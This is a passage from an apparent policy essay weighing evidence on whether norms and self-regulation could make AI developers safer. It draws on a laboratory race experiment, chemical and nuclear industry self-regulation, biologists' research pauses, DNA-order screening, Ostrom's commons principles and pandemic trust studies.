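In an unplanned analysis of the 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.61 in the fullest version of the analysis, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time after a rival chose it.

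That number depends on the method. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of 0.28, which is just short of statistical significance and would take the same person from 50 to 57 percent. They also warn that neither figure shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

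If the whole association is causal, which is a generous assumption, getting a rival to switch from Unsafe to Safe would lower a player's own chance of choosing Unsafe by 7 to 15 percentage points. Using these figures in place of the 22 percent in the earlier chain gives an overall reduction in danger of 0.7 to 1.5 percent. This estimate assumes that the rival does switch, so a norm that only might make it switch would reduce the danger by less.

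The title's claim about falling behind is weaker than it sounds. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, as one would expect from race models in which a comfortable lead lets a player be careful. But this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe herself, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that players who are behind take more risks, but it is too early to base policy on it.

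### Why this race doesn't test concern for others

The payoffs also limit what we can learn about cooperation. In any one round, two unsafe players earn twice as much as two safe ones, but over a whole race the setback changes this. Here is what a player can expect from a race of average length, nine rounds, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
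|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, both players do better if both are safe, and being unsafe in every round against a safe rival isn't worthwhile. But players are still tempted to cheat a little, because a single unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback from that one round would be less than 7 percent.

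The harm, however, falls only on the player who took the risk. A player who chooses Unsafe may keep her rival from winning the prize, but she can't destroy what the rival has, so even if she cared deeply about the rival's safety, she would have nothing to protect it from. At 90 percent risk, a player can even earn more by losing on purpose. If she starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival, she stays half a step behind, never faces a setback, and earns about 17 points, more than twice what she would earn by being unsafe from the start. Coming second would not protect an AI developer from a global catastrophe.

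The players couldn't talk to each other either, and nobody measured what they thought the rules of decent conduct were. But they saw each other's choices after every round, which is more than AI companies can see of each other's precautions. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to a visibly reckless competitor, but not about whether a norm would have restrained that competitor.

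### Role play, and the experiment that is missing

Role play comes closer to the real setting. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as AI companies and governments in an imagined future. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, discusses the exercise. Such exercises can reveal moves and disputes that nobody thought to put in a payoff table. For example, a government might take over a company halfway through an agreement, or two players might disagree about whether a new system violates the agreement. People who would have to negotiate a real agreement can practise and find gaps in its terms.

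We can't use a role-playing game to estimate how likely its outcomes are in reality. Players lose nothing if their imagined world ends, and the organisers decide what each action leads to, so players will learn that racing is deadly if the rules make it so. Without comparison groups, we also can't tell whether a friendly ending came from the players' norms, the organiser's hints or the wish to finish on good terms.

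None of these studies combines a race in which one player's carelessness can ruin everyone with norms or communication that vary between groups. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. Researchers could adapt their race to fill the gap by making a winner's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Some pairs would play in silence and others would exchange messages. A third set would learn, truthfully, that most earlier players had chosen Safe and thought others should too. Researchers could ask players about their expectations every round, as Szekely and colleagues did, to check that the norm had formed before judging whether it worked.

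Running the original version alongside the new one would help isolate concern for others. A player's unsafe choices would carry the same risk to herself in both versions, but they would endanger her rival only in the new one. If players were more careful in the new version from the first round, before anyone could retaliate, that would be hard to explain by selfishness alone.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If half of all pairs get through the race without a disaster, and messages change this by 22 percentage points, researchers would need about 80 pairs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were half that size, they would need about 320. Fernández Domingos and Han had between 49 and 70 pairs in each condition.

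## Comparing with industries and scientists who agreed safety rules

Outside the laboratory, chemical companies, nuclear utilities and biologists have all tried to agree safety rules when one member's mistake could hurt the rest. Real money was at stake, and some of the rules lasted for decades. But no one was randomly assigned to follow them, so researchers can easily credit a rule with improvements that would have happened anyway.

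For each case we need to know what the members agreed, who checked that they complied, what happened to members who broke the rules, and whether members became more careful than similar non-members. Only the chemical industry offers much evidence on the last question, because many chemical companies never joined and can be compared with those that did.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for what careless ones did. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible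 Care and required every member to take part.

Members agreed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These covered what a company should set up and whom it should employ, but not how clean or safe it had to become. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

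King and Lenox could check the results because US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They studied emissions up to 1996 from 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry began to improve faster, while members carried on at about their old pace. Because members were still improving, a comparison of members alone before and after 1990 might have made the programme look successful.

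This doesn't prove that the programme slowed members down. Companies that joined were already dirtier than others in the same line of business, and some may have joined because membership made them hard to tell from cleaner companies. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

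Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took another approach to the problem of who joins. They looked for things that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but shouldn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs it less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to belong to a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants elsewhere should show how membership affects pollution.

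Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution was falling by 4 percent a year on average, so the increase cancelled about three and a half years of progress. The estimate would be biased if Dow used in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, but that bias would make membership look cleaner than it was, so it can't explain the increase. The exact figure is less certain than the direction. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its tests and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in a few. None of this work found that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution.

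### Fewer accidents under the same programme

The same two economists then studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

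Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The estimates therefore depend on what members' accident rate would have been without the programme. The larger estimate is right only if that rate would have been 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The same method gives a rate of 6.70 for the accidents most closely related to the codes. The two figures cannot both be right, because those accidents are only some of the ones included in the 4.31.

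The larger estimate is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. The matching estimate is more believable. It implies a reduction of about 29 percent, because members had 1.59 accidents and would otherwise have had 0.66 more. Even this figure is uncertain, because matching can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure.

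Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think this is because the two improvements differed in what they cost a company and what it gained. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents with closer attention. Workers also have their own reasons to want a safe plant. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and since the law didn't limit several of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing in return. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at quarterly meetings, which may have been enough to get them to do things that were already in their interest.

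If AI developers respond the same way, a shared norm should help most with precautions that also protect the company, such as preventing the theft of its systems, and least with expensive ones that mainly benefit others. The earlier estimate of a 2 percent reduction in danger assumed that half of all changed decisions lead to real precautions. Every member of Responsible Care had decided to adopt the codes, yet the extra benefit for pollution seems to have been zero or worse. For accidents it may have been many times larger than 2 percent, a difference that a single average for the effect of norms would hide.

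### Adding outside inspectors

Many people blamed the programme's poor results on pollution on the lack of independent checks. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test this explanation. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

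This is probably because inspectors can only enforce what the rules require. If a code sets no limit on pollution, a company can pass inspection and pollute as before. An AI company that hires an auditor to confirm that it followed its own safety policy could likewise get a clean report because the policy requires very little.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees gives the best-known account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and calls its success surprising. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when a disaster at any plant could have turned the public against all of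 them.

INPO inspects each plant using teams drawn largely from the rest of the industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes how these inspections worked around 2010. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. Each site was inspected every two years. Teams watched operators handle simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists because INPO didn't want plants to focus only on meeting listed requirements.

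INPO has no legal power over the utilities, but a bad assessment can still hurt them. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among INPO's tools. The utilities sponsor the group that insures them, and that group receives INPO's reports, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's auditors.

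INPO reports serious problems at particular plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. A utility therefore risked losing the income from a reactor if it ignored its peers, while chemical companies risked only an uncomfortable meeting for ignoring Responsible Care.

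INPO shows its assessments only to the managers concerned and a few others. It told the auditors that people would be less open if the results were public. But this secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge plants' safety. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982, the NRC had also cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar ones. The auditors found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, but the earlier cut shows that self-regulation can replace public oversight as well as add to it.

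### How much of the improvement came from INPO?

The indicators improved enormously. According to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007, and workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. Shutdowns matter for safety because most begin with an emergency stop, which puts extreme stress on equipment, as David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) explain in *Learning by Accident?*

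It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there were no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC was also tightening its oversight and mentions this in the same fact sheet. Operators were gaining experience, and they had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns whether or not anyone inspected them. Rees may be right that self-regulation transformed the industry, but the trend would look much the same if the regulator had caused most of the improvement.

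INPO inspects plants at different times, which could help researchers separate the explanations. They could check whether recently inspected plants improve faster than those still waiting. This would measure the effect of an inspection but not the effect of belonging to INPO, which might keep plants careful between visits.

The absence of another American meltdown is even weaker evidence. About 100 reactors running for 30 years add up to 3,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were one in 3,000 per reactor per year, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be 37 percent. The industry therefore tracks smaller failures. AI developers would need similar measures, such as how often a system gets around a safeguard in testing.

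Ellis also asks why other industries haven't managed to copy INPO. American utilities mostly served separate regions, so they competed little with each other. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. A strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, pushed the idea, and membership was effectively compulsory. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would be very reluctant to let in engineers from rival companies, even though those engineers would make excellent inspectors.

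### Biologists who stopped their own work

Biologists have agreed several times to hold back from research they thought might be dangerous. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but no one is known to have broken the pause.

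The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into rules for the laboratories it paid for. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their grants.

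The race to copy the gene for insulin soon tested the safety rules. In 1977 it emerged that one of the competing laboratories, at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the funder had certified it. The scientists said they had destroyed the results and started again with approved material. An earlier short pause had been easy for researchers who expected to resume their work, but even a minor delay was hard to accept when they were competing for a valuable prize.

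Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause, but we can learn very little from it about whether pauses prevent disasters. The feared accidents didn't happen after work resumed, and the funder relaxed its rules within a few years. If the danger was always small, even perfect compliance can't have prevented much harm.

The 2012 pause on bird flu research came later in the process, after two laboratories had made the H5N1 virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, again with no known breach. The signers included the leaders of both teams, so the people whose cooperation mattered most were easy to identify. But the pause did not settle whether anyone should do the work at all. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a wider group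 of experiments for three years.

### When one scientist is enough

Editing the genes of human embryos is a harder test, because many more people could do it. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the procedure was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

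The norm was real. Most people who could have done what He Jiankui did had held back, and the reaction showed that they thought he should have too. But no one was responsible for watching for violations. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none stopped him. The punishment may deter others, but it came after the girls were born, and a prison sentence after an AI catastrophe would also come too late to help.

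Commercial pressure is also growing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, which they aim to use eventually to prevent disease in children.

Scientists have tried to agree on limits to mirror-life research before anyone can create a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to try to create one, and funders not to pay for such attempts, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

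They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. In 2026 the restraint still depends mainly on researchers' promises and funders' decisions, and by that estimate nobody has yet been able to break it by building one. Agreeing early helps because no company has built a business around the forbidden product. But the norm's success so far is no evidence that it would survive if building a mirror bacterium became easy and profitable.

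### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers have measured compliance more directly among companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies have promised to check their customers and refuse suspicious orders for genetic material from dangerous organisms. An industry group founded in 2009 says its members, who have all agreed to screen, account for about 80 percent of the world market. But in a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that screening should have stopped. The share of an industry that has agreed to a precaution can be a very poor guide to how well the precaution works.

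Screening also costs money and can drive customers to a less careful competitor, so companies that want to screen have a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Governments have moved slowly. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law.

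### Which features went with real change?

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Who checked | What a breach could cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | The companies themselves until 2005 | In practice, very little | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010 | Other utilities and a regulator | Higher insurance costs or a shutdown | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
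| Recombinant DNA pause | A small research field | Colleagues | Reputation | No known breach |
| H5N1 pause | A few laboratories | Colleagues | Reputation and perhaps funding | No known breach |
| Embryo editing | Any capable laboratory | Nobody in particular | Prison, after the fact | Breach in 2018 |

Shared reputation can't be enough by itself, because the chemical companies had as strong a reason to protect theirs as the nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox suggest that it can even misdirect members' efforts. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a chemical company suffers from pollution mostly when the public notices it, so its trade association can help members by improving public opinion without reducing emissions. A global catastrophe would hurt AI companies directly, but day to day they may feel damage to their reputation much more.

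Inspection alone doesn't seem to be enough either, judging by what happened after 2005. King and Lenox think self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to find problems and have nothing to gain from hiding them. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, likewise says that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaigners and an impartial check on compliance.

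That fits the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care, but the contrast can't prove it, because INPO also had fewer members, less competition and a technology that was easier to compare across plants. With five cases and at least as many differences between them, we can't tell how much each feature contributed. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that AI companies shouldn't expect INPO's results from a promise that lacks most of INPO's features. Like the utilities, the leading AI developers are few, but they have far more to gain from getting ahead of each other, and they have so far relied largely on voluntary commitments.

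### Looking for the failures

These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 40 industries adopt safety codes, the codes do nothing, and safety improves in 20 of them for other reasons. Someone who studied only those 20 industries would find a safety code in every one, and probably committed leaders and regular meetings too, but the other 20 might have had the same things.

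The oil spill commission describes two failed voluntary schemes that are rarely included in lists of models to copy. In 2004 the US agency that oversees financial markets let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies also avoided regulation of toxic coal ash by following their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

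Even a fair list of codes wouldn't be enough, because industries adopt codes when they are in trouble. Jennifer Nash, who compiled a list of environmental codes from US trade associations, found that they appear in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. If a code follows a terrible year, the next few years will probably look better whatever the code does. Researchers should therefore follow every code on the list from the day it began, and compare its members with companies that had an equally bad year but didn't sign a code.

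## Judging whether cooperation can grow from communities to the world

Elinor Ostrom guarded against this bias in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by comparing communities that had kept a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system productive, some for centuries, with others that had not. Many communities had made their own rules, watched each other and fined people who broke the rules, and in this way had escaped the ruin that Hardin predicted.

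The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule, dating from 1517, that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers didn't rely on trust alone to enforce it. Anyone could count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

The successful communities shared eight general features, which Ostrom called design principles, but no single specific rule. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles against 77 detailed cases drawn from 91 later studies, and split three of the principles in two. The table gives the share of cases in which the community managed its resource successfully, calculated from the paper's counts.

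| Principle | Success where present | Success where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 79% | 8% |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 71% | 36% |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 80% | 0% |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 74% | 27% |
| 4. Monitors watch the users and the resource | 76% | 14% |
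| The monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Penalties that grow with the offence | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Small bodies work within larger ones | 68% | 36% |

Each row includes only cases with enough information, which number from 22 to 63 depending on the row, and the zero comes from only five communities. Support was weakest for the eighth principle, which matters most for extending cooperation beyond a single community, and its link with success could plausibly be due to chance.

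These gaps don't show how much a community would gain by adopting a principle. Communities that can agree to hire a monitor may be good at cooperating anyway, so the gaps may overstate the benefit of monitoring. They can also understate it. In a study of 95 community forests in India that Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was in trouble. The same author also often judged both whether a community had succeeded and whether it met the principle, so knowing that a forest was healthy may have led the author to judge its rules more favorably.

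### Cooperative people and working rules

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) had 679 members of 49 Ethiopian forest groups play a one-off public goods game like the one in Zurich. About a third were conditional cooperators, but the share varied widely between groups. Groups with a larger share had more healthy young trees per hectare, and their members spent more time patrolling the forest.

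This is rare evidence that behaviour in a laboratory game predicts how people treat a real resource. But the cooperation could partly be a result of the for
est's success, since people who live beside a well-kept forest may learn that cooperation works. Rustagi's later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, tries to account for how the groups formed and how they differed beforehand. It finds that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone. If AI companies are similar, safety rules and cooperative values may each achieve little in a company that lacks the other.

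The best evidence on monitoring comes from randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, which Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) report in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Outside organisations trained and paid local people to keep track of a forest or water supply and tell their neighbours what they found. The researchers assigned 400 communities to get monitoring and 347 to go without. They found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it, all by modest amounts.

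In the case studies, 76 percent of communities with monitors succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those without. The modest effects in the trials suggest that much of this gap comes from existing differences between communities that choose to monitor and those that don't. But the trials measured gradual changes over about a year, and monitoring that a community designs itself may work better than monitoring brought in from outside.

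Monitoring also worked without reliably strengthening norms. Purohit, summarising the trials in a brief of the same title, reports that the researchers asked people whether they disapproved of damaging the resource and whether they would help protect it. Monitoring raised this measure of norms in Liberia, lowered it in Peru and had no consistent effect overall. So inspecting AI companies might improve their conduct even if surveys of their staff showed no change in attitudes.

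In every one of the six countries except Brazil, at least 80 percent of the communities assigned to monitoring did some every quarter. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* finds that communities were less likely to start monitoring if their leaders or members found it hard to coordinate. Monitoring can help people cooperate, but a community may already need some cooperation to start it.

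### What changes with scale

All of these communities were small. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asks whether Ostrom's principles apply to global resources, such as the climate, and to the risks of new technologies. He points out that a local commons has between tens and a few thousand users, who know they are using it, share a culture and suffer together if they ruin it. They can also learn from their mistakes, because fish stocks and forests recover within a lifetime.

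A global commons can have billions of users from every culture and political system. Most damage it as a side effect of something else, such as driving to work. The people who will suffer most are often not the ones who gain most, and they may live on another continent or not yet be born. Learning from experience is also hard, because some damage is permanent and we have only one planet, so we can't compare results with another.

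The AI race resembles a village in some of these respects and the world in others. A disaster could hurt billions of people, but only a few companies are building the most capable systems, and they know they are taking risks. Far fewer people therefore have to change their behaviour than with climate change. Cultural differences are also smaller than those between whole populations, since many AI researchers read the same papers and use the same methods.

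Rapid change is a greater problem. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern note in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries but often fail when change is rapid. Törbel's rule could last because the amount of hay a cow needs barely changes over the centuries. A rule that limits AI systems by the computing power used to train them may stop working as soon as someone finds a way to get the same result with less.

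The communities Ostrom studied could also usually correct their mistakes. If a village allowed too much grazing one summer, it could tighten the rule the next year. A mild first penalty makes sense for a farmer who takes slightly too much water, because the harm is small and the warning may be enough. If one careless AI release could be catastrophic, the mild penalties would have to come well before the release, for example when a company skips a test or reports a fault late.

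### Which principles survive

Stern thinks most of the principles still apply, with changes. He rejects only the first, because drawing a boundary around the users of the atmosphere makes little sense. He also has doubts about fitting rules to the conditions of a whole planet. The first principle may work better for AI than for the climate, because training the most capable systems takes large data centres that are hard to hide. It would become less useful if smaller groups could build equally dangerous systems.

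Stern's biggest changes concern who takes part and who monitors. In a village, the people who use the pasture are also the people who lose if it fails, so a monitor who answers to the users answers to everyone affected. But when a few companies profit from a risk that everyone bears, a monitor who answers only to the companies leaves most of those at risk unprotected. Stern therefore wants monitors to be independent of the users and to answer to everyone affected, who should also have a say in the rules. He warns that the largest users are usually best placed to measure their own activity but have a reason to under-report it.

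He also qualifies Ostrom's point that governments should let users make their own rules. Users who can shift the burden onto others may make rules that do so, and higher authorities sometimes have to limit their freedom. This is a reason to be wary when AI companies cite Ostrom in favour of self-regulation, because the communities she studied governed risks that they would bear themselves.

For large problems, Stern adds the principles that societies should invest in science, discuss the results with the people affected, plan for rules to change and use several kinds of institution. He argues that when the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. This temptation would make an uncertain threshold even more dangerous than it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where players knew the odds.

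Stern's list is a sensible guide to what might be missing from an AI agreement, but meeting every item on it wouldn't show that the agreement will work. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argue that lessons from small groups carry over because local and global problems have the same logic. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved very differently when a single feature of the game changed. Cox and colleagues studied only communities, so they remain unsure whether the principles work at larger scales. Stern reached his verdict by reasoning through each principle, and he acknowledges that there are few global successes to learn from.

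### Cooperating with people in other countries

A world agreement would also require people to make sacrifices for foreigners. In *Globalization and human cooperation*, Buchan and colleagues (2009) studied whether people do this in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each player could keep her tokens, put them into an account shared by four local people, or put them into a world account shared by those four and eight people from other countries.

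| Where a token goes | Player gets | Her local group of four gets in total | All twelve get in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local account | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| World account | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

A selfish player keeps every token. A player who cares only about her local group puts her tokens in the local account, because the group as a whole gets no more from a token she gives to the world than from one she keeps. Giving to the world makes sense only for someone who also values what foreigners get, or who hopes they will give in return.

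People in more globalised countries gave more to the world account relative to the local one, and so did people whose own lives were more globalised, for example through work or contact with people abroad. Buchan and colleagues think that global connections widen the group to which people feel they belong. People who already felt that way may also have sought out those connections. In a follow-up study, *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), they found that people who identified more strongly with the world gave more to it, even after controlling for what they expected others to give. Identifying with humanity may therefore increase cooperation beyond the effect of trusting others to contribute.

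But most people still favour their compatriots. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, from other countries and of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with their compatriots, to a similar degree across the countries studied. They did so even when their choices were private, so a wish to look loyal can't be the whole explanation.

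The bias didn't grow with the cultural distance between two countries. This suggests that people from very different cultures aren't especially hard to bring together, which is mildly encouraging for cooperation between the United States and China. But the experiment can't show how people would treat a country they see as a dangerous rival, and earlier experiments with football fans found that rivalry made people much less willing to help.

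### People are more willing than others think

Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would. On average, 69 percent said they would, but people guessed that only 43 percent of their fellow citizens would. The share willing to give was 62 percent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 percent in the poorest fifth.

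A gap of this size could decide whether people cooperate. In the earlier assurance game, a laboratory would be careful only if it put the chance of a careful rival above 50 percent, so it would be careless at an estimate of 43 percent and careful at 69 percent. If AI developers underestimate each other's willingness to be careful in the same way, correcting their estimates could make them safer.

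However, the lower number could be closer to the truth. Nobody in the survey had to pay, and people often promise more than they give. Someone who guessed 43 percent may have been thinking of how many would actually hand over the money. To find out which number is closer, researchers would have to ask people for real contributions and compare the results with the guesses.

Correcting such beliefs seems to change behaviour a little. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre and colleagues told some Americans how many of their compatriots tried to fight global warming, or thought that people should. Those Americans then gave somewhat more money to a climate charity. The money was a windfall from the researchers, so we can't assume that a company would give up a lead in a race for the same reason.

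### Trust and care during Covid-19

The pandemic let researchers study care for others on a much larger scale. In 2020, people everywhere could lower a shared danger by staying at home, though this meant some sacrifice. In *Civic capital and social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Barrios and colleagues (2021) used mobile phone data and surveys to see who stayed at home. People with a stronger sense of civic duty kept their distance more, as did residents of American counties and European regions where that sense was more common.

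The difference persisted after American states began to lift their restrictions, while the virus was still spreading. In the repeated Spanish experiment, by contrast, cooperation fell as soon as the risk did. Together, the two studies suggest that norms can keep people careful without rules, as long as people still believe they are in danger.

Counties with a strong sense of civic duty may also have had more people who could work from home, or whose political views made them take the virus more seriously. Staying at home during the pandemic also protected the people who did it, so it is an imperfect measure of their concern for others.

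*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a much larger comparison published in the *Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found fewer infections where people trusted each other and their government. It estimated that, if trust was the cause, there would have been 40 percent fewer infections worldwide had every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people (95 percent uncertainty interval 24 to 51). The corresponding figure for trust in government was 13 percent (6 to 18). Official scores of countries' pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infection rates.

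The 40 percent figure is far above the earlier estimate that norms would cut the danger from AI by about 2 percent. One possible reason is that high-trust countries differ from others in many ways, including how well they are governed. The researchers called their analysis exploratory, and they had to estimate missing cases because many countries counted infections poorly.

Another reason is that slightly more careful behaviour can prevent a large share of infections in an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others in one country and 1.1 in another, about 8 percent fewer. If each country starts with one case, the twentieth round of infections has about 38 people in the first and 7 in the second, which is 82 percent fewer. The benefits of precautions against a single AI catastrophe don't compound like this, so the Covid-19 figure shouldn't replace the 2 percent, even if trust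 caused all of it.

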